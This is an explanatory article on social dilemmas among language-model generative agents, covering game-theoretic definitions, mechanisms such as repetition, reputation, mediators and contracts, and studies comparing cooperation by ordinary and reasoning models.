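# Mitigating social dilemmas among generative agents in simulated societies

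## Social dilemmas and generative agents

A generative agent is a software agent whose actions come from prompting a large language model, usually with a written description of a character and a store of memories. Researchers put groups of them into games, simulated towns and simulated fisheries and record how they treat one another. Many of these settings contain a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking more or giving less, but all end up worse off if everyone does this than if no one does. Researchers try to prevent this outcome by changing the agents' instructions, the training of the underlying model, or the group's rules. Game theorists and social psychologists were studying such dilemmas decades before large language models existed.

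### The structure of a social dilemma

The classic definition of a social dilemma comes from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980). Each person receives a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, but everyone receives a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. Defecting means serving oneself at the group's expense, and it need not involve malice or a broken promise. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when residents are supposed to cycle or walk. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better by driving, and a resident who cycles breathes the drivers' exhaust. Yet all the residents are worse off if everyone drives than if everyone cycles.

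The smallest social dilemma has two players. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a district attorney holds two suspects apart and offers each the chance to confess. A lone confessor goes free while the other suspect gets the maximum sentence, two confessors get moderate sentences, and two who stay silent get minimum ones. Experimenters usually drop the story and keep the payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for cooperation among language models, use these numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

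| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better by 1 either way, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. When the same pair plays many rounds, experimenters also require two cooperators to earn more together (here 4) than a defector and a cooperator do (here 3). Otherwise the pair could do just as well by taking turns defecting.

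The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player starts with an endowment and chooses whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, contributors or not. Take three players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5. If all three contribute, the pot of 3 grows to 4.5 and each player gets 1.5. If one holds back, the pot of 2 grows to 3 and everyone draws 1 from it, but the player who held back (the free-rider) still has its endowment and finishes with 2. One player's payoffs look like this:

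| | Neither of the others contributes | One contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Keep** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping is better by 0.5 in every column, because a contributed unit grows to 1.5 and the giver gets back only a third of that. With n players and a multiplier r, the game is a dilemma whenever r is between 1 and n. Everyone gains if all players contribute, because r is above 1, but each player gets back only part of each unit it contributes, because r is below n.

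Dawes wrote the general case as two inequalities. Let D(m) and C(m) be the payoffs to a defector and a cooperator when m of the N players cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N). In the three-player game above, D(2) = 2 is greater than C(3) = 1.5, and D(0) = 1 is less than C(3).

Dawes also warned that repeated two-player games do not represent social dilemmas in general. With two players, all the harm from a defection falls on one player, who knows who caused it and can retaliate in the next round. In a larger group, the harm is spread across many players, and the defector may stay anonymous. A player who retaliates by withholding its own contribution also hurts everyone else in the group. A remedy that works for two agents may therefore fail in a larger group.

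### Commons and stag hunts

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. Dawes illustrated the incentive to overuse one with the pasture from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". If ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull, an eleventh bull would bring every animal down to 900 pounds. A herdsman who adds the eleventh owns two bulls that together weigh 1,800 pounds, a gain of 800, but the total weight on the pasture drops from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

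Players in a public goods game are tempted to withhold contributions, but one player's use of the good leaves no less of it for the others. Users of a common-pool resource are tempted to take too much, which does leave less for everyone else. If the resource regrows, overuse also reduces what is available later. After a bad round of a simple public goods game, players can start again with new endowments, but a fishing village that empties its lake cannot fish again. Agents in GovSim's simulated fishery face the same risk. *Analyzing Collective Action* (Ostrom, 2009) lists both kinds of game, along with the prisoner's dilemma and games of trust, among the usual models of collective-action problems.

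In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 2, and a failed stag hunt 0. If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to a hare gets 2 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, so the hunters face the coordination problem of settling on the better of the two. With these payoffs, a hunter should choose the stag if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

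Researchers disagree about whether the stag hunt is a social dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separates two reasons to defect: greed, the extra a player earns by exploiting a cooperator, and fear, the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both, each worth 1 in the table above. The stag hunt has only fear. Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will give way, has only greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) also counts all three games as social dilemmas, while *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls the prisoner's dilemma "strict" and the other two "partial". Dawes's definition excludes the stag hunt because a hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also leave it out of their four dilemmas and use it as a baseline.

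Dawes's narrower definition is more useful for judging remedies. In the stag hunt, a believable promise to cooperate is enough, because the listener then wants to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a listener who believes the promise still does best by defecting, which earns 3. Evidence that conversation helps agents cooperate is therefore much weaker if it comes from a stag hunt.

### How a generative agent works

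*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term with a simulated town, Smallville, whose 25 inhabitants were run by a version of ChatGPT. Park and colleagues note that verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand for steps in a program.

Each agent starts with a paragraph describing its occupation, its family and some of its opinions of the neighbours. The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores the pieces as the agent's first memories. At every later time step, the program sends the agent observations of whatever is within its visual range, such as "the refrigerator is empty". It adds each observation to the memory stream, a growing list of sentences, and records when the observation was created and last used.

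The whole list is too long for a prompt and full of trivia, so the program retrieves a selection. It scores each memory on three things:

- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval, so a memory that has lain untouched for a day keeps about 89 percent of its value.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got 2 and asking someone out on a date got 8.
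- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using the angle between numerical representations of the two texts.

The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds the scores with equal weight. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

Generative agents make shallow choices when they have only raw observations to draw on. Park and colleagues asked an agent named Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, and with observations alone he picked the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. Their architecture therefore adds reflection. Once the importance scores of recent events sum to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions they can answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for general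 insights that cite the supporting records, and stores these insights as new memories. When Klaus's memory included the reflection that he cares about research, he picked a fellow researcher instead.

Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over hours. Without a plan, the model sent the agent Klaus to lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. The program therefore has the model outline the day in five to eight parts, then divide these into hours, and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The model receives the latest observations and either continues with the plan or reacts and rewrites the rest of it. It describes the agent's action in a sentence, which the program turns into movement and changes in the surrounding objects.

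Not every study uses all of these components. The survey *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides agents into profile, memory, planning and action modules, and many of the agents it lists have only short-term memory. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, each agent gets the rules, an instruction to maximize its own points and a record of the last three rounds.

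When many agents share an environment, they can observe one another's actions. They also spread news through conversation. One Smallville inhabitant told another in a grocery store that he was running for mayor, and soon the town was discussing his candidacy. In a social dilemma, agents can use conversation to make promises, accuse one another or report who overfished. Sharing an environment also creates scarcity, since one agent can finish the food that another had planned to eat. Memory errors can also harm other agents. Park and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to retrieve a relevant memory or embellished one, so an agent may break an agreement because the agreement was missing from its prompt. An experimenter who sees only the broken agreement could mistake the memory failure for greed.

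### Two aims of the research

Some researchers want to know how AI agents will treat one another once people deploy them to trade, negotiate or buy things. Tewolde and colleagues have this aim and regard a failure to cooperate as a safety risk. Because such research studies the language model itself, its relevance depends heavily on how closely the model and prompt resemble what people will deploy, not on whether the model behaves like a person. A finding can go out of date with the next model release.

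Other researchers want to use agents in place of human participants. Mou and colleagues note that experiments with people are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes ethically risky, and that agents which reproduce human responses could help researchers predict how people will react. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, also count large-scale social science simulations among the new kinds of research that such agents enable. For this purpose, agents must respond as real people would. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank agents' interview answers by how believable they were, but a believable answer can still be a wrong prediction of what a human would do.

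The two aims call for different designs and different interpretations of the same result. Telling agents to maximize their own points is reasonable for studying how a self-interested deployed agent plays. But when agents stand in for people, that instruction sets aside much of what Dawes thought made people cooperate, which was altruism, norms and conscience. If agents overfish a lake where human fishers would have stopped, a safety researcher has identified a hazard, while a social scientist has evidence that the agents are a poor model of people.

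### What studies vary, and where they intervene

Studies with fixed-payoff games vary the payoffs, the co-players and any added mechanism, such as repetition or a contract. Some use cross-play, which has every combination of models play one another. Shared-resource simulations vary the stock, the group's members and whether the agents can talk. Training studies change the examples or rewards a model learns from. Studies of institutions add or remove norms, leaders, sanctions and laws. Studies of open-ended worlds fix much less in advance and mostly vary the population and its surroundings. Comparisons with humans keep the game the same and replace people with agents.

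In all of these, an experimenter can intervene on the agents or on the rules. Dawes drew much the same distinction for people, between changing the payoffs and relying on motives other than payoff. In the three-player public goods game, for example, an agent gains 0.5 more by keeping its endowment than by contributing it. The experimenter can change the rules by adding a fine of more than 0.5 for keeping, which makes contributing the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the payoffs as they are and use a prompt or further training to make the agent care about the others. Contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other two players' payoffs by 1 in total, so an agent that values their gains at more than half its own will contribute.

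Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting and training depend on the goodwill of whoever deploys the agent. In the game above, an operator who leaves out the prosocial instruction while the others include it receives the free-rider's payoff of 2. Tewolde and colleagues' own mechanisms aim to make cooperation benefit selfish agents, without removing any of the original options or adding payoff from outside. But as Dawes pointed out long before, someone has to change the rules and provide the resources to do so. Moving from no contributions to full contributions gains each player 0.5, so if enforcement takes more than that from each player, the group ends up worse off than if no one had contributed.

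Norms are harder to classify. Dawes put them "somewhere between conscience and coercion" because people often follow a norm without any threat of punishment but may be punished if they break it. In a simulation, the experimenter can separate conscience from coercion. A norm that exists only as a sentence in the agents' memories works through the agents. If the program also fines violators, the norm works through the rules as well.

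## How rules can make cooperation rational

If the agents are to stay selfish, new rules have to make cooperation each agent's most rewarding choice. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) argue for this standard in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because selfish defectors can exploit agents that learn only to raise the group's total reward. Game theorists have several tests of whether a choice serves a player's own interest, some much more demanding than others.

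### Dominance and equilibrium

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It weakly dominates the other if its payoff is never lower and is sometimes higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so a player can choose without predicting what its partner will do.

Other dilemmas take more steps of reasoning. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. Entrusting the money earns the investor 10 if the partner shares and 0 if not, while holding back earns 6 or 4, so neither action dominates. But the partner always does better by keeping the returns, earning 20 rather than 10 if the investor entrusts the money and 4 rather than 2 if the investor holds back. An investor who sees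 this holds back, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. Their traveller's dilemma takes more steps still. Two sellers each pick a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A price of $4 weakly dominates $5. Once both sellers have ruled out $5, $3 weakly dominates $4, and the same reasoning then takes them down to $2.

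Dominance often fails to settle a game, and game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Strategies s* are an equilibrium if u_i(s*_i, s*_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_−i) for every player i and every alternative s_i, where u_i is player i's payoff and −i means everyone except player i. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is an equilibrium, because in each of the other three outcomes at least one cooperator would gain by defecting.

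Tennenholtz points out two weaknesses of this test in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*. It protects a player only if all the others stick to their strategies, which the player may have no reason to expect. It also ignores joint moves, even though two defectors would both gain if they switched to cooperation together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together, and the prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium.

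In games with several stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose that after the prisoner's dilemma the row player can give up 1 to reduce the column player's payoff by 5. The row player plans to defect, and to punish the column player only if it defects too. The column player then does best to cooperate and get 0, since defecting would give it 1 − 5 = −4. The row player gets 3 and never has to punish. Neither player can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the column player did defect, carrying out the threat would lower the row player's payoff by 1 without any benefit. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that the players never reach if they follow the plans.

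Some familiar remedies fail even the weakest of these tests because defection remains dominant under them. Tewolde and colleagues list non-binding talk, letting one player commit to its strategy first, and a third party that only recommends actions.

### Repetition

Let the same two players meet again after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability. In the strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it, each expects

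2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so its expected losses match or exceed its gain if it expects at least one later round. At the value Tewolde and colleagues use, δ = 0.8, the players expect four later rounds, and cooperation yields 10 while defection yields 7.

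The threat to defect in every round after a defection is credible because each player then expects the other to defect whatever it does, and the best reply to that is to defect. Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. In a known final round, a defection cannot be punished later, so both players defect. Because nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

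The same comparison gives the threshold in other games. If a player gains g by defecting once and then loses l in every later round, grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ ≥ g/(g + l).

| Game | Gain from defecting once | Loss in each later round | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Trust game (the partner) | 10 | 6 | 5/8 |
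| Traveller's dilemma, both at $5 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |

Agents that see only the last three rounds can still deter one another from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, a defector gains 1 but then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium for such limited histories, not a subgame perfect one.

Under grim trigger, an agent that defects once because its program failed to retrieve an agreement ends cooperation for good. In the three-player game, cooperation ends for a bystander too. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With these payoffs, it deters defection when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger, but a player that has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of retaliation.

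### Reputation

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so somebody else has to retaliate. This is indirect reciprocity, in which players treat a partner according to how it has treated others. Tewolde and colleagues give two conditions for it to sustain cooperation: players must see enough of their partners' past, for example through gossip or a review system, and they must be likely to play again.

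It is harder to decide how much of the past agents need to see. Suppose Ana defects on Ben, who has a clean record. Cara then meets Ana and defects on her, and Dan later meets Cara. With first-order information, Dan sees only that Cara defected, and he may defect on her in turn. With higher-order information, he also sees that Cara defected on Ana after Ana had defected on Ben, so he can treat Cara's defection as a deserved punishment.

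When Cara decides how to treat Ana, she has to consider how Dan will treat her later. Defecting on Ana earns her 1 instead of 0 in that round. But if her later partners punish her for it, she loses 1 in every round that follows, so she does better to cooperate with Ana. A player that cooperates but never gives up payoff to punish defectors is a second-order free-rider, and the simplest example is an agent that always cooperates.

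If enough agents cooperate unconditionally, defection can earn more than cooperation. Suppose δ = 0.8, players draw partners at random from a large population, and a share q of the population cooperates with everyone while the rest punish defection. A player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and an average of 1 + 2q in each of the four expected later rounds, for a total of 7 + 8q. A player who cooperates earns 10, so defection earns more when q is above 3/8. When q is above 1/2, no continuation probability is high enough to deter a defector.

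Tewolde and colleagues' proof for reputation relies on a rule called the Standing norm, which removes the penalty for punishing. All players start good, and a player turns bad only by defecting on a good partner, so Cara stays good when she punishes Ana, who is bad. Two good players cooperate, and if either player is bad, both defect. Cara gains 1 by punishing Ana and loses nothing later, so even a selfish player has enough reason to punish. A player who defects on a good partner gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, the same trade-off as under repetition.

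To apply the norm, Dan has to know whether Ben was good when Ana defected on him, which depends on Ben's earlier partners and on their partners. The proof therefore assumes an unlimited history that includes partners' partners. With only first-order information, Tewolde and colleagues prove just a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat to punish may not be credible. Researchers disagree about whether a reputation system should report the longer history. Tewolde and colleagues cite experiments in which simple first-order rules described people's behaviour better.

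### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Its plan is public, so players know in advance what it will do in every case. Tennenholtz stresses that it cannot force anyone to use it and that its only power is that players can rely on it. For the prisoner's dilemma, let the mediator cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third action, and the row player's payoffs are:

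| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating gives the same payoff as defecting in the first two columns and 1 more in the third, and a higher payoff than cooperating in all three. It is therefore weakly dominant, and if both players delegate, each gets 2. Tennenholtz adds that this outcome is a strong equilibrium, since no joint move would make both players better off.

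With more players, the mediator also needs a rule for when to stop cooperating. In the three-player public goods game with the multiplier raised to 2, each player gets 2 if all three delegate and the mediator contributes for everyone. If one player stays out and keeps its endowment, a mediator that maximizes the payoffs of its two remaining members still contributes for them, because that earns them 4/3 each instead of 1. The outsider gets 4/3 on top of its endowment, or 7/3, which is more than the 2 it would get by delegating. Ivanov and colleagues found this problem when they trained mediators by trial and error to raise total welfare. Some agents refused to commit so that they could exploit those who had, and the researchers had to add constraints that made committing worthwhile.

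A mediator can remove the temptation to free-ride by contributing only if every agent delegates to it. A single refusal, even by a faulty agent, then ends cooperation for everyone else. The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) can also respond to the actions of agents that don't delegate, so in principle it could keep cooperating if those agents contribute voluntarily.

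### Contracts

Under a contract, players agree in advance to transfer payoff to one another depending on their actions. Let a player who defects on a cooperator pay that cooperator 1.5. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does, so it is strictly dominant. Any payment above 1 has this effect. When both players cooperate, neither pays the other.

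The contract needs no outside money because the defector pays. Tennenholtz describes a different kind of mediator, which can promise players rewards from its own funds but cannot take anything from them. This mediator can bring about an outcome for free only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not, so here the mediator would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 every time.

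A contract can also produce payoffs that the original game does not contain. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a player who can earn 1 for itself or give its partner 10 and get nothing. If the partner commits to paying the player 5 for the generous action, each ends up with 5.

### A theorem covering all four

Tewolde and colleagues combine these results in one theorem. Let s* be a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and let a be a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to s*, meaning u_i(a) > u_i(s*) for every i. Then the players can obtain the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium under either mediation or contracts. The same holds under repetition, and under reputation with higher-order information, if the continuation probability is high enough. The combination a need not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example,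 s* is mutual defection and a is mutual cooperation.

The proof extends the idea of grim trigger to all four mechanisms. Every player plans to play a and to switch to s* if anyone deviates. Because s* is itself a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by refusing to play it, so the threat is credible. Under repetition, deviating gives a player a limited one-time gain but lowers that player's payoff by u_i(a) − u_i(s*) in every later round. These losses outweigh the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

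Mediators and contracts need an extra step because the players also have to choose one. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each player proposes a design, all of them vote, and they play under the winner. In equilibrium, each player proposes the mediator that plays a if everyone delegates and s* otherwise, approves only that mediator, and plays s* if any other wins. A player who expects this of the others gains nothing by backing a rival design. The contract proof follows the same steps, using a contract that makes each player pay a large sum to every other player who plays their part in a. These payments cancel out if everyone complies.

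The ideas behind the proof are older. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, and some of them cover more games than this theorem does. The unified version adds a common starting point for comparing the four mechanisms. All four can support cooperation in principle, so differences in how well language models do under them, which Tewolde and colleagues went on to measure, must come from something the theorem leaves out.

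### What the theory leaves open

The theorem proves that a cooperative equilibrium exists but does not guarantee that players will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. In a repeated game, a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect. A player whose partner will not delegate gains nothing by delegating, and a contract that only one side accepts has no effect. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contract designs exclude the worse outcomes, but these designs can divide the gains very unequally.

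Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each player picks either grim trigger or permanent defection, with δ = 0.8. Two grim-trigger players expect 10 each, and two defectors expect 5 each. If a grim-trigger player meets a defector, the defector expects 7 and the grim-trigger player 4. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice for a player who thinks the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above one in four. Delegating to the mediator requires less trust, because a player who delegates never does worse than one who defects.

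The theory also assumes enforcement. For a contract to work, somebody has to observe the actions and collect the payment. Players must also be able to transfer payoff to one another, which they cannot do by handing over an object that only its owner values. A mediator has to carry out its published plan. Repeated play needs no outside enforcer, but the game must be likely enough to continue.

Even perfect enforcement may not help if players can make binding offers on their own, without the other side's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, use a game in which two contributors get 2 each, two non-contributors get 0, and a lone contributor gets −1 while the other player gets 4. Suppose each offers the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then a best reply for both, which looks like a solution. But the row player can do better by replacing its offer with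 a promise to pay the column player 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes:

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player has made contributing expensive for itself, so it will not contribute, and the column player now prefers to contribute alone. The row player gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Either player can secure almost 3 this way if the other makes no offers. Mutual contribution yields only 4, which cannot give both players 3, so no stable pair of offers leads both to contribute. Jackson and Wilkie find the same temptation in two-player commons problems, where each user wants to pay the other to hold back while still drawing heavily itself.

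Jackson and Wilkie show that unilateral side payments can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. By the same calculation, they can do so with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because a player making offers alone can then secure only 2, which mutual cooperation already provides. Tewolde and colleagues' summary that such payments fail in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore too broad. Whether the payments work depends on the exact payoffs, and two games with the same dominant action can have different outcomes. Requiring both sides to accept a contract helps, although Jackson and Wilkie warn that a player may still undo the agreement with a later offer unless the contract forbids such offers.

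Cooperation is easier to support with three players than with two, which is unusual for a social dilemma. With two players, one can cancel the other's promise to pay a penalty by promising to refund it. If the penalty is split between two other players, either of them would have to refund twice what it receives to cancel it. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, unilateral offers can support any outcome that everyone likes at least as well as some Nash equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by having an idle third party hold a deposit. The advantage can disappear if all but one of the players coordinate their offers. The order of offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie expected it to make little difference, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports more room for efficient equilibria when two players make offers in turn than when they make them at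 once.

In all of these results, only the players' payoffs count. Jackson and Wilkie apply their analysis to two firms that compete on price and earn nothing in equilibrium. Each firm can promise to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts. Both can then hold the monopoly price and split the profit, at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the danger of collusion, and one of their four dilemmas, the traveller's dilemma, illustrates it. Its cooperative outcome is for two sellers to keep their prices at $5 when competition would bring them down to $2.

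## Defection in games with no mechanism added

Some early language models were unusually forgiving. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated as long as the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated. Forgiveness lowered a model's score, because the opponents played the same way whatever it did, so constant defection would have earned the most points. Fontana and colleagues note, however, that *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had found that models could be particularly unforgiving.

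### Reasoning in a one-shot game

In 2025, researchers began to report that models trained to reason cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a disputed finding that people who decide quickly contribute more. In the paper's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either contribute them all or keep them all. The pot doubles and the four share it equally, so a contributor gets back 50 points for the 100 it puts in. Each player ends with 200 if all contribute and 100 if none do, while a lone free-rider gets 250. The game lasts one round, and the prompt contains no goal.

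When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o answer directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write out reasoning steps first, cooperation dropped by about 60 percent with five or six steps and was 33 percent with fifteen. In a separate test, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect and respond again, which cut cooperation by 57.7 percent.

Neither test fully isolates the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a goal the prompt had not mentioned. Asking a model to answer again may also change its answer, regardless of any reasoning.

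Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They added a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 100 times those in Tewolde and colleagues' version. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
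|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Keeping the points, o1's usual choice, is the dominant strategy for a selfish player in a single round, but it is harder to defend when the game is repeated. Li and Shirado had groups of four, covering every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. A player who defects on three cooperators gains 50 points once, then loses 100 in each later round if cooperation collapses. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three. Yet all-o1 groups cooperated only about 20 percent of the time throughout.

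The all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, and the all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. These figures appear to be each group's combined gain beyond its endowments, out of a possible 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds and o1 contributed more, so neither model followed a fixed rule.

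### Letting agents choose a sanctioning group

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes sanctions an optional remedy for defection. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joins a group with or without sanctions, then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 before the members split it. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3.

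If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than it gained. But every agent would prefer that the others spend the tokens on punishment. The program also reshuffles the agents' labels each round, so a punisher cannot track a particular offender.

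| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
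| o1-preview* | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

*One run only; the other models had five.*

The four ordinary models all contributed more on average than the five reasoning configurations. With o1-mini, contributions eventually fell to zero as agents abandoned the sanctioning group. One o1-mini agent wrote that, without sanctions, contributing nothing maximized its own payoff.

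With sanctions available, agents running o3-mini on high effort averaged 36.95 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. At the same contribution level but without punishment, they would have averaged about 47.5. This is a single run, but it illustrates Dawes's point that a group can lose more through enforcement than it gains from cooperation.

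Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the payoffs for the two most extreme models, with one run per variation. Llama-3.3-70B contributed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, so its contribution apparently did not depend on the return. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini's contribution fell from 5.39 to 1.43, even though each contributed token returned more. Careful self-interested calculation would not explain that drop, because keeping everything was already the selfish choice in a single round.

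The researchers had GPT-4o classify the agents' written justifications. Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5 percent of contribution decisions by agents from the increasingly cooperative models and in 28.1 percent of those by agents from the increasingly defecting model. This is weak evidence about what caused the agents' choices, because an agent that has decided to contribute will tend to justify the decision in cooperative terms, whatever led to it.

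### Does reasoning cause defection?

In every model family that Li and Shirado tested, the reasoning version cooperated less in both games, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, and turning it on reduced the number of cooperative choices by only 4 in one game and 6 in the other. The other three pairs are separate models that Li and Shirado assume share much of their training, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the difference within each pair.

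Without any reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude with extended thinking defected in 4. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. Average contributions also rose with reasoning effort across the three settings of o3-mini, which is evidence against the claim that reasoning leads to defection.

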